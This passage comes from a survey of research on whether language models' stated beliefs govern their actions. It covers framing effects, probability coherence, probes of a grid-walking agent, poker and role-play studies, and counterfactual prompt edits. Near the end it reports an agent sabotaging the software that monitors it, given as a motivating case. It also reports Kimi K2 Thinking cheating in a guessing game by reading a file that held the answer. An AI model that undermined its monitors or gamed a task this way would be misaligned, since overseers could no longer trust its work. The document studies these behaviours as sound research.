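A framing effect occurs when rewording the same decision problem changes the choice. The matched prompts can reveal such effects through a comparison of the threshold fitted to each prompt with the threshold that the prompt implies. Smolin and Wilder report this comparison for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds are closest to the implied ones and barely depend on the framing. Those of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B are further away. The weaker models often need a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing. For example, a model might act at 30% when the prompt states costs and at 50% when it offers a bet, although both prompts imply a threshold of 33%.

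Smolin and Wilder interpret this as one belief read on inconsistent scales. The choices in every framing still rise with the same z, so a weak model can have a degree of belief without holding it as a probability to compare with a threshold. They don't call the model's reluctance to bet irrational, because it could reflect risk aversion.

Their interpretation assumes that the framing doesn't change the belief, which is doubtful for small models. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models with 2 billion to 12 billion parameters on cases such as a student who might drop out of university. They asked for a probability from the evidence alone, then asked again in a new conversation that gave the same evidence and a decision to make. The stakes changed but the evidence didn't, so the probability should have stayed the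 same. When the models answered without reasoning, it moved by about 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for sampling noise. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability given in the same reply. A fitted threshold that is too high could therefore mean that the model weighed the stakes wrongly, or that mentioning a bet lowered its belief.

Further training reduced both problems. Yamin and colleagues trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. Afterwards the models kept their probabilities almost as stable in new framings as in familiar ones, but less stable on new subjects. Their choice of action improved about as much on new subjects as on familiar ones, but less in new framings. When training left out a whole type of framing, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves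 in 16% to 43% of decisions of that type. The models had apparently learned something closer to a set of separate procedures for weighing costs than a general rule.

Wording can also affect choices in ways that matched thresholds don't test. In a classic framing experiment, the same programme is described as either saving 200 of 600 people or letting 400 die. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found that, without additional information, all six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. With four cards of information available, it fell to 10 points or less in four models, but GPT-4o mini's grew slightly, from 60 points to 66. These models are older than GPT-5.6 Terra, so their results don't contradict Terra's consistency across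 thresholds, costs and bets. But that consistency doesn't guarantee that Terra's choices would stay the same if the wording switched from lives saved to lives lost.

### Whether the belief belongs to the model or to one run

All runs of a model share the same weights, but each run produces its own text. Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the weights alone, to the weights with a particular system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), or to the weights with a whole conversation. The answer affects what counts as a contradiction. If a model gives conflicting answers in two conversations, one believer may be inconsistent, or there may be two believers.

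Smolin and Wilder measured this by branching the models' reasoning. They took 30 cases from each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about every case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then returned to the end of each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability five times. This gave 25 answers per case from each model, in five groups of five, with the answers in each group following from the same piece of reasoning.

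About half of the variance in the answers lay between the five groups. If the belief depended only on the weights and the case, the groups would have had about the same average. For example, if the answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for each piece of reasoning would typically be about 7 points from the overall average, and answers that shared the reasoning would typically vary by about 7 points around their own average.

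A second experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning for each case, with all 16 questions following each piece. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, though those still predicted one another to some extent. A model's weights therefore give different runs similar beliefs, and each run's reasoning then moves its belief.

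Part of the explanation is probably that the later answer simply continues the text. If the reasoning ends with "this player is very suspicious", a high probability is the natural thing to write next. But the agent's actions continue the same text, so a belief that exists partly in the written reasoning is no less useful for predicting them. Locating beliefs partly in the text is also close to the view of Chalmers, who attributes quasi-beliefs to the thread of a conversation. The larger limitation is that neither of the two models is among the strongest in the study, and stronger models might reach the same view more reliably each time.

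The branching results also clarify what z measures in the main experiment, where each of the 16 answers followed its own reasoning. In that setting, z captures what the runs had in common, and differences between their reasoning count as noise. Someone monitoring one agent at work needs to know what it believes in that particular run. The best way to find out is to copy the agent's conversation so far and question the copy, since the agent may reach a different view in a new conversation about the same case.

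A model's implied belief can shift even within a single run if it hasn't been written down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, as in Twenty Questions. The target implied by their answers shifted over the conversation, so the models apparently had no choice as stable as the one a person can hold in mind.

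### Probabilities that contradict one another

All 16 questions concern the same event, so a model could answer them with perfect consistency and still give probabilities for "she has kidney disease" and "she does not have kidney disease" that add up to 130%. Research on the coherence of models' probabilities tests for such errors, and the same question about separate runs arises there.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about groups of related future events. For instance, a film's chance of scoring at least 95% with critics can't be higher than its chance of scoring at least 90%. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the models usually broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked about a whole group in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one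 of 30. Some of the difference may come from arithmetic, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 62% can easily give 38% for the opposite. Some may come from noise, because answers that vary by several points between chats will rarely add up to exactly 100%.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asks each question in three wordings to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. He tests the law of total probability, the weighted-average rule that every model broke in the earlier medical tests. For a news source that may be careful or careless, for example, he asks in separate conversations how likely its report is to be true, how likely the source is to be of each kind, and how likely the report is to be true for each kind. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had larger discrepancies, equal to each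 other in average size. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's varied about as much with the wording, but around values other than zero, so averaging would leave part of the inconsistency. That remaining part is stronger evidence against a single set of beliefs. Potash's prompts contain the evidence needed to work out the answers, so the good results may not extend to open questions about the future, like those of Filbry and colleagues.

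Language models appear to be worse at updating probabilities on new evidence than at keeping static probabilities consistent. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone in at most 10% of items. But when the evidence for an event grew stronger or weaker in steps, their probabilities moved in the wrong direction in 27% to 47% of items.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model's belief updates depart from Bayes' rule. They compare several ways for a model to take in evidence. With some, its updates are nearly Bayesian, and with others it seems to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the model often does better on the task when it uses a rule of thumb.

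For example, suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20% risk of being ill, and that a positive test is three times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is not. After a positive test, Bayes' rule turns odds of 0.25 into odds of 0.75, a probability of 43%. If the model instead answers 60% when asked directly, it contradicts its own numbers. But if a positive test is really six times as likely in someone who is ill, 60% is correct. The model's stated view of the test was wrong, and its direct answer drew on more accurate information. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' explicit picture of the probabilities is inaccurate. A direct question about the event may therefore predict a model's behaviour better than a calculation from its other stated beliefs, even though the calculation is more coherent.

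### Could the latent number be severity instead?

The variable z might measure how alarming a case looks, with no separate estimate of how likely the disease is. A patient with diabetes and heart disease is more likely than most to have kidney disease, and may also have more to lose from a late diagnosis. Alarm could raise both the risk the language model states for her and its willingness to screen her, while meeting every restriction in the statistical model. The survey experiments have a similar problem, because a language model that predicts a large effect also tends to be more confident about its direction.

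The fitted thresholds are the best evidence against the alarm explanation. As the prompts lower the threshold from 33% to 5%, the strongest model's switching point falls roughly in step, in all three framings. Alarm has no natural units, so a model acting on alarm would have no reason to switch at 10% when the prompt makes a missed case nine times as bad. To do so, it would have to convert its alarm into something very like a probability. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report supporting evidence from emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They found that capable models change their recommendations when the stated costs change, so the same predictions can lead to quite different policies.

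Smolin and Wilder also try two more flexible statistical models. One gives each case a second latent number, which can push any decision up or down. The other lets the curve relating z to each decision bend at seven points, as long as it never falls. Neither predicts the answers noticeably better than the simpler model.

The check with a second number has two limits. First, if severity and likelihood nearly always rise together in these cases, a second number would add almost nothing. Second, 12 of the 13 decisions come with their own standard, so a model that follows instructions would ignore severity there even if it weighed severity heavily elsewhere. A better test would use cases in which one is high and the other is low, such as a small chance of something grave and a large chance of something trivial.

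Their third check tests whether z leaves out any information the model had about the true outcome. If z leaves nothing out, then once z is known, a decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. In the earlier example of 200 patients with the same stated risk, 45% of the treated and 15% of the untreated were ill, which would score 25% on their measure. The capable models average less than 5%. The check is slightly too easy to pass, because Smolin and Wilder estimate z from all 16 answers, including the decision they are testing. Even so, the low score suggests that part of the mismatch between stated probabilities and medical decisions in the earlier tests came from relying on one noisy number.

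None of these checks shows that z causes the answers, since the same features of a patient's profile could produce each answer separately. The results do give good evidence that z predicts the answers of capable models on this kind of question.

### Beyond single yes-or-no decisions

Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work. In practice, an agent usually faces more than two possibilities, gathers evidence as it goes, and makes choices that affect what it learns next.

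Filbry and colleagues tested something closer to this with invented proteins. A model had to identify which of eight classes a protein belonged to by running experiments and updating its probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right class was, on average, at least 30 points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent on the simpler version of the task. Capable models can evidently maintain useful probabilities over several steps and more than two possibilities. But the study compares the model's overall success with the ideal agent's and doesn't check whether each choice of experiment followed from the model's belief at that point.

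Some evidence suggests that models can fail to use their beliefs over a longer conversation. *BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, evidence spread over many turns. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts behind the evidence, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the outcome that depended on those facts. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might do better. Still, an agent that infers the right thing early in a task may fail to use it later, and a test of one decision at a time would miss that failure.

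## Finding the step at which an agent fails to act on its belief

An agent that walks into a wall may have misread the map, read it correctly but preferred the wrong square, or had the right information and goal but still made the wrong move. These failures need different fixes, and comparing a belief with the final decision doesn't tell them apart. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to separate them in a puzzle small enough for them to compute the best move from every position. Other groups have looked for the failing step in card games, arithmetic and games of trust.

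### A grid with a key and a door

The puzzle is a 9 by 9 grid made of text characters. A locked door blocks the way to the goal, and the agent has to walk over a key before it can pass. The agent can stand on 39 squares, and there are 142 valid combinations of position, key and door. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. At every step it sees the whole grid and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier moves. It reasons, then moves left, right, up or down.

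Okcu and colleagues recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 attempts. For comparison, they also had the model choose a move directly from the prompt, before any reasoning. Nothing in the grid is hidden, so an ideal agent would have no uncertainty about its situation.

To estimate what the agent believes, they trained probes to read its position, the key and the door from its activations. One set of probes used the last three tokens of the prompt, and another the last three of the reasoning. They then multiplied the three probes' probabilities and rescaled the products over the 142 valid states to get a decoded belief q(s), the probability of each state s.

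They inferred the agent's preferences by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from choices to the values that would explain them. Each state gets a value g. If T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from s, the method assumes that

Pr(a | s) = exp g(T(s, a)) / Σ_b exp g(T(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all four moves b. It then adjusts the values until this formula gives high probabilities to the moves the model actually made. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for moves made before and after reasoning.

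### Splitting a loss into two parts

Write V(a) for the expected value of a move under the decoded belief, V(a) = Σₛ q(s) × g(T(s, a)). If the agent chooses move a, its belief-action gap is

gap = max_b V(b) − V(a).

An agent may also lose value because it is unsure where it is. The value of information measures this as the expected gain from learning the true state before choosing:

value of information = Σₛ q(s) × max_b g(T(s, b)) − max_b V(b).

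The two add up to the expected regret, which is the total loss compared with an agent that knows its state.

Suppose the decoded belief puts the agent in square A with probability 80% and in square B with probability 20%. From A, moving up leads to a square worth 5 and moving right leads to one worth 0. From B, the values are reversed. Moving up is then worth 4 on average and moving right is worth 1, while an agent that knew its square would always get 5. If the agent moves right, its expected regret is 4, of which the gap accounts for 3 and the value of information for 1. If it moves up, the gap is zero and its expected regret is 1, all of it due to uncertainty.

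### The gap falls while the decoded belief blurs

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Over the same interval, the decoded belief became less certain, with its entropy rising. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one state, and it rises as the probability spreads out.

| | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
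|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's move match its belief without making the belief more precise. But the probes also became less accurate after reasoning. In states absent from their training data, their accuracy on the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. The position probe named the exact square in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after, and it came within one square in 95.5% of cases before and 60.8% after.

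This matters because a blurrier probe can shrink the gap even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. In the example with two squares, if the decoded belief in A drops from 80% to 60% and the agent still moves right, moving up is worth 3 and moving right is worth 2. The gap therefore falls from 3 to 1, and the value of information rises from 1 to 2. At 50%, the gap would be zero.

The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe's best guess was right both times. But the decoded beliefs still became more spread out, and most of these decisions must have come from states in the probes' training data, because the position probe was rarely right on new ones. The 762 decisions in unseen states are better evidence. Entropy rose only slightly there, and the gap still fell by 37%, compared with 43% overall, so blurring probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

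The inferred values also predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Because the values come from the agent's own moves, a closer fit makes those moves look more consistent whether or not the agent has improved. Consistent mistakes can look like preferences. If an agent drifts to the right whatever the map shows, the method will assign high values to squares on the right. An agent that is trying to reach the goal but miscounts the route will also seem to prefer the wrong square, so the split doesn't cleanly separate bad goals from bad planning.

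The grid setup comes from Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), who found a similar loss of detail in the same model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They suggest that reasoning reorganises the activations to represent less of the surroundings and more of the next move. If so, the agent may know its position as well as before, and the probes may get worse because the last three tokens of its reasoning are a poor place to look for it. The model's own answers fit this explanation. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points and asked about the neighbouring walls, the key and the door. The answers became slightly more certain once the model had settled on a move, with entropy falling from 0.392 to 0.336 bits. The size of the fall in the gap is therefore weak evidence about how well the agent uses its beliefs, and the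 experiments that don't rely on the probes are more informative.

### When the choice settles

In one of these experiments, Okcu and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short at up to 80 points per decision, over 1,276 decisions, and forced it to choose a move each time. In the median case, the forced choice stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. The model gave its eventual move a probability of about 35% early in the reasoning and 92% in the final quarter. The same rise appeared before the text had mentioned any move as a candidate, so the model was not just repeating a move it had already written.

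The forced choice changed six times on average before it settled. The settling point can also be identified only in hindsight, because even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, there was a 9% chance that the forced choice would change later.

When the agent's forced choice changed as it reasoned, its beliefs about the grid almost never changed too, which suggests that it was not correcting its view of the grid. In the decisions where the experimenters also asked their six questions about walls, key and door, the choice changed 682 times, but an answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The choice went from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those.

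The six questions covered only the key, the door and the squares next to the agent. Choosing a good route also depends on walls further away, and the questions would not have detected a changed belief about one of those. The obvious explanation is that the model had the facts and used them badly, but it may instead have been wrong about those walls. The answers were still relevant to the choice, since adding them to a statistical forecast of whether a good choice was about to turn bad modestly improved Okcu and colleagues' forecast.

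In the three clearest cases, the agent walked into a wall. When asked separately about the same grid, with part of its reasoning included, the model correctly answered that the square was blocked. These cases show that the model could recognise the wall, but not that it did so while deciding, because a question about one square prompts the model to check that square.

### Changing the text works better than editing the activations

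To find out what controls the model's move, Okcu and colleagues took the opening part of the reasoning from one decision and attached it to the prompt of another. Across 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move matching the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 16% to the move matching the actual grid. The effect was about as strong when they transplanted the first tenth of the reasoning as when they transplanted the first nine tenths.

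Adding a single sentence could do the same. The sentence said that the model should double-check and that the correct move was its current second choice. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, the forced choice always switched to the suggested move. Even when that probability was 95% or more, the choice switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

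These results show that the text of the reasoning affects the choice, but not how. Reasoning transplanted from a different position describes that position, so it may change the model's view of its situation as well as its plan. The inserted sentence names a move but gives no facts about the grid, so its effect shows that the model follows a conclusion already in its text, not that it acts on a belief.

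Editing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could read how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing the full activations at one layer with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

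The model may still use this information. Knowing how decided a model is doesn't reveal which move it favours, so this may have been the wrong place to edit. The edits also left all the earlier reasoning unchanged, so the model could still draw on it. And no edit known to control this model's moves was available to show that the method can work.

Testing one model in one fixed grid can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Because every decision used the same layout, the probes and values may also reflect features of that map. In tests by Arghal and colleagues, the same model reached the goal every time on similar puzzles, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. If it played nearly as well here, values that predict fewer than half of its moves describe its goals poorly.

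### Information that a probe can read and the model doesn't use

Studies of other models and tasks also support the view that a fact readable from a model's internal activations need not guide its behaviour. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models, including gpt-oss-20b, in games with hidden information. In four of five tasks, probes recovered the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models stated it when asked. Some of that advantage may arise because the probes were trained on many games with the correct answers supplied.

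In a repeated game with two actions, Sobotka and colleagues worked out the best reply to the strategy that the probe decoded from the model's activations. The model often gave that reply a probability above 90% when it was listed first, but a much lower probability when it was listed second, even if the decoded belief clearly favoured it. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias towards the first option, but didn't reliably earn the models more points.

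The gap between detecting a problem and acting on it is clearer in arithmetic. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), models with 3 to 8 billion parameters worked through problems in which the experimenters had silently replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe on the models' activations could distinguish altered problems from clean ones almost perfectly, but its score was almost useless for predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer. The error was about equally detectable in the activations whether or not the model recovered from it. A probe trained to predict recovery might do better.

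Sometimes an agent writes out the information it then fails to use. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 models press buttons with unknown average rewards, a task in which an agent does best by trying enough buttons before settling on one. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was, they chose the button with the best rewards so far 64% of the time. Further training that rewarded good outcomes narrowed this gap between reasoning and action. Many newer models go through similar training, so these figures may overstate the problem in current agents.

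### Poker and the two links in a decision

Whether such a gap appears can depend on how it is measured. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* that models' poker actions diverge from their reasoning. They had a language model score, from 0 to 2, whether the reasoning implied the action. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) splits the comparison into whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning and whether the action follows from the conclusion.

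The models nearly always acted on the decision they stated. When they had to write that decision on a line of its own, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a simple program instead searched the reasoning for phrases like "should raise", the apparent rate was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini, but the program often picked up an option that the model had considered and rejected. A language model acting as judge should make fewer such mistakes, but it also has to infer a conclusion from prose. The low rates were easy to achieve, though, because the models wrote the decision and the action in the same message.

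To examine the other link, Wang had Haiku write down its chance of winning the hand, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Pot odds are the share of the final pot that a player must pay to stay in. With 50 chips in the pot and 10 to call, they are 10/60, or 16.7%. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 5 percentage points above them, and otherwise call. In one hand Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%, so the rule required a raise. Haiku called instead, saying its hand was only of marginal strength.

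Of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, 38% came from a poor estimate of the chance of winning, 33% came from misapplying the rule, and 29% were close calls. All but one of the 218 misapplications were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors were misapplications, and about half came from poor estimates.

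Wang describes the misapplications as failures to follow the agent's own stated rule, but Haiku only copied that rule from the prompt. The rule is also crude, since raising with a 42% chance of winning against several opponents isn't obviously right. Haiku may have had a sensible belief about its hand and disagreed with the instruction, in which case it failed to obey more than it failed to act on a belief. The one-sidedness of the errors is also hard to interpret. Wang argues that arithmetic mistakes would go in both directions, but when a rule often requires a raise, a model has many chances to be too cautious and few to be too bold.

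### Playing a character against one's own forecast

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies beliefs about other people. Researchers increasingly have models play characters in simulated experiments, and they want to predict how a model will play a character. In the trust game, a player with $10 chooses how much to send to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and decides how much to return.

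Mannekote and colleagues asked three models how traits such as age or openness affect trust, then had each model play 50 characters and compared the predicted ranking of groups with the ranking in the role-play. A score of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. They also put beliefs into the role-playing prompt, either the model's own or versions they had altered slightly or heavily. Each score in the table compares the model's play with the belief for that row.

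| Belief in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Mannekote and colleagues reminded models of their own beliefs, which they call self-conditioning. This made the Llama models' play much more consistent, which suggests they had not been fully using those beliefs, but Gemma's consistency disappeared. The scores are rough because they are medians over a few traits, and a trait with only two groups, such as citizenship, can score only 1 or −1.

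Mannekote and colleagues conclude that imposed beliefs undermine consistency. A simpler explanation is that the models mostly ignored them. Llama 3.1 70B's play had a correlation of 0.5 with the original belief, and the slightly altered belief had a correlation of 0.8 with the original. If the model had ignored the imposed belief, its play should have had a correlation of around 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the slightly altered belief and 0.1 with the heavily altered one. The actual correlations were 0.30 and 0.20. The experiment therefore gives little sign that a researcher can install a belief in these models just by stating it, though newer models may respond better.

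In a separate test, each model forecast the moves it would make as one character over several rounds against a partner who always returned a fixed amount. The forecasts were usually less accurate for rounds further ahead. An early forecasting error can affect all the later forecasts, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model stopped acting on its beliefs.

### Where the break tends to appear

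In the poker and grid studies, an agent usually carried out an action once its text named that action. Wang measured this directly, and in the grid, inserting a single sentence was usually enough to produce the action. The failures happen earlier, when the agent has to turn a fact into a choice. That step is long in the trust game, where the agent has to turn a general belief about older people into a dollar amount for one particular character. The grid agent only had to connect a wall with a move, but it still sometimes failed.

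Mannekote and colleagues can't say which step failed, because they measure only the belief and the final play. Wang can identify the step, but only for a rule supplied in the prompt. Okcu and colleagues come closest to following a belief all the way to a move. Their evidence is strongest where they question the model directly or change its text, and weakest where it depends on inferred values. Someone checking an agent at work will learn little by comparing its last sentence with its action, since the two nearly always match. It is more useful to ask the agent about the facts the action depends on, such as whether the way is clear, and compare its answers with what it did.

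## Changing the scenario to find what a choice depends on

Before asking an agent about the facts behind an action, an investigator has to work out which facts those are. The most direct way is to change one feature of the scenario and see whether the action changes too. Researchers call the changed copy a counterfactual prompt. Suppose a model orders a kidney test for a patient with diabetes. If it stops ordering the test when the investigator deletes "diabetes" from the record, its choice depended on that word or on something it inferred from it.

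The technique is older than language-model agents. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) covers earlier methods in which people edited a few words of a text by hand to change the label a program gave it, and newer ones in which a language model writes the edit. With an agent, the investigator can also change the files it reads, the person it is writing to, or the replies from its tools.

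### The procedure

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure in a study of model forensics, their term for investigating why a model did something suspicious. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, advised the project. Their motivating example is a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent might be scheming or merely confused, and the two call for different responses. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

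1. Read many transcripts, including the chain of thought, and list possible explanations.
2. Use a control scenario to rule out dull explanations, such as a misunderstood question.
3. Edit one feature, choosing an edit for which rival explanations predict different behaviour.
4. Run the model many times on both versions and compare how often the behaviour occurs.
5. Read the new transcripts to check that the edit had the intended effect and no others.
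6. Combine edits, because one cause can hide another.
7. Look for support from a method that could go wrong in a different way.

### Why a model warned investors

In the most detailed case, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The email would go out automatically that afternoon. A legal review in the files revealed that the company's main client was a government agency in Myanmar that used the product to track the Rohingya minority. Kimi disclosed the problem in the email in 65% of runs. In most of the others, it improved the email without mentioning the problem.

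Human rights, the law, the investors' interests, and the lack of regular checks on the automated workflow all came up in Kimi's reasoning. Singh and colleagues edited the scenario to test whether Kimi's choice depended on each of these.

| Change to the scenario | Runs in which Kimi disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Client tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention of the unsupervised workflow | 51% |
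| Legal review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| Legal review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Prompt says disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Company is in Sweden | 59% |
| Several motives removed together | about 3% |
| Legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |

Removing the ethical content reduced disclosures more than removing any other single feature, but more than half of them remained. Kimi's disclosures evidently depended on several features, and the rate approached zero only when Singh and colleagues removed most of them at once.

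The 30-point drop could understate or overstate how much ethics mattered. In a version where Kimi had to give a reason for each change it made, the edit eliminated any mention of human rights, but Kimi still gave ethical reasons in 26% of runs, down from 84%. Some of the ethical motive survived the edit, so the true effect of ethics could be larger than 30 points. But the edit also weakened the legal and financial reasons for disclosure, because a company that tracks vehicles is a safer investment than one that helps to persecute a minority. The true effect could therefore be smaller.

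Kimi's stated reasons suggest a different ranking of its motives than the edits do. When it disclosed, it nearly always cited investor protection and legal compliance, and it cited them more often than ethics, but the edits aimed at those two motives each lowered disclosure by only about 10 points. However, how often Kimi mentioned a reason does not show how much that reason mattered. When Singh and colleagues made Kimi rank its motives, it usually put human rights first.

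Singh and colleagues also changed the recipient but kept the legal review the same. Kimi disclosed in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a possible buyer of the company. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. The researchers conclude that Kimi was protecting people with money at stake. An agent that objected to the surveillance and would tell anyone about it would not have disclosed at such different rates.

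That is plausible, but changing the recipient changes more than the money involved. A board, unlike a reporter, is entitled to read an internal legal review, and a client's conduct is more relevant to a funding pitch than to a letter about rent. Kimi may have been following ordinary norms about who should be told what. Testing an email to someone with a right to the document but no financial stake, such as an unpaid trustee, would help separate the two explanations.

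### Causes that hide one another

Singh and colleagues found that moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first. They then tried the same change after removing the main ethical and legal triggers. They also varied a sentence saying that the company's investor materials described the client vaguely, without naming it.

| Disclosure with the main triggers removed | Sentence about vague materials kept | Sentence removed |
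|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the sentence lowered disclosure by 10 points in the Sweden scenario but had no effect in the Myanmar scenario. Either feature was apparently enough to prompt some disclosures, so those disclosures still occurred when only one feature was removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is a serious problem for any method that changes one thing at a time, because removing either cause alone changes nothing, and an experimenter might conclude that neither matters.

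Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Six features that can each be present or absent give 64 scenarios, and each scenario has to be run enough times to measure how often the agent makes a given choice.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If a behaviour occurs at rate p₁ in the original and p₂ in the edited version, with n runs of each, the 95% interval for the drop is approximately

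(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For a drop from 65% to 35% with 30 runs of each version, the standard error is 0.123, so the interval for the real effect is 30 points plus or minus 24, or about 6 to 54 points. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs. With 100 runs of each version, the interval is 17 to 43 points, and with 300 it is 22 to 38.

Small effects take many more runs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 65% to 55% requires about 370 runs of each version. Interactions are harder still to detect, because they compare two differences, each with its own noise. In the Myanmar and Sweden table, changing the country makes a difference of 5 points in one column and 16 in the other. With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the confidence interval for the 11-point gap between those effects would run from about −2 to 24. It is reasonable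 to interpret the gap as a hidden influence of the country, but establishing that would take more than 100 runs per cell.

The formula works badly when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a behaviour never occurs in n runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width. A better estimate is that the true rate is probably below 3/n. Singh and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which work properly in such cases. For one occurrence in 86 runs, the Wilson interval is 0.2% to 6.3%.

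Testing many edits creates false discoveries. If an investigator tries 15 edits that have no effect, and the tests are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will produce an interval that excludes zero. The remedy is to rerun the promising edit with fresh samples.

A thousand runs of one email give a precise rate for that email, but a slightly different email might have a different rate. For example, when Singh and colleagues stated in two scenarios that the company's conduct was lawful, disclosure fell from 62% to 33% in a scenario about clearing people from land for government building, but by no more than 9 percentage points in one about selling nicotine to young adults. They couldn't fully explain the difference.

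### Edits that miss their target

An edit may change something the experimenter didn't intend. In another scenario from Singh and colleagues, Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024, and the replies of "higher" or "lower" were wrong 30% of the time. The game's source code included the location of a file containing the number, and the model cheated by reading that file in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers described the task as a casual game instead of a capability test, cheating fell to 56.5%.

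The 20-point drop may understate how much the pressure of a test contributes to cheating, because in the casual version the model more often treated the task as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it a new reason to look for the file. Making the replies more reliable in steps gave a clearer result. The model cheated less as the replies became more reliable, and when they were always correct it cheated in only 8.1% of runs. Most of the cheating therefore depended on how hard the game was to win honestly.

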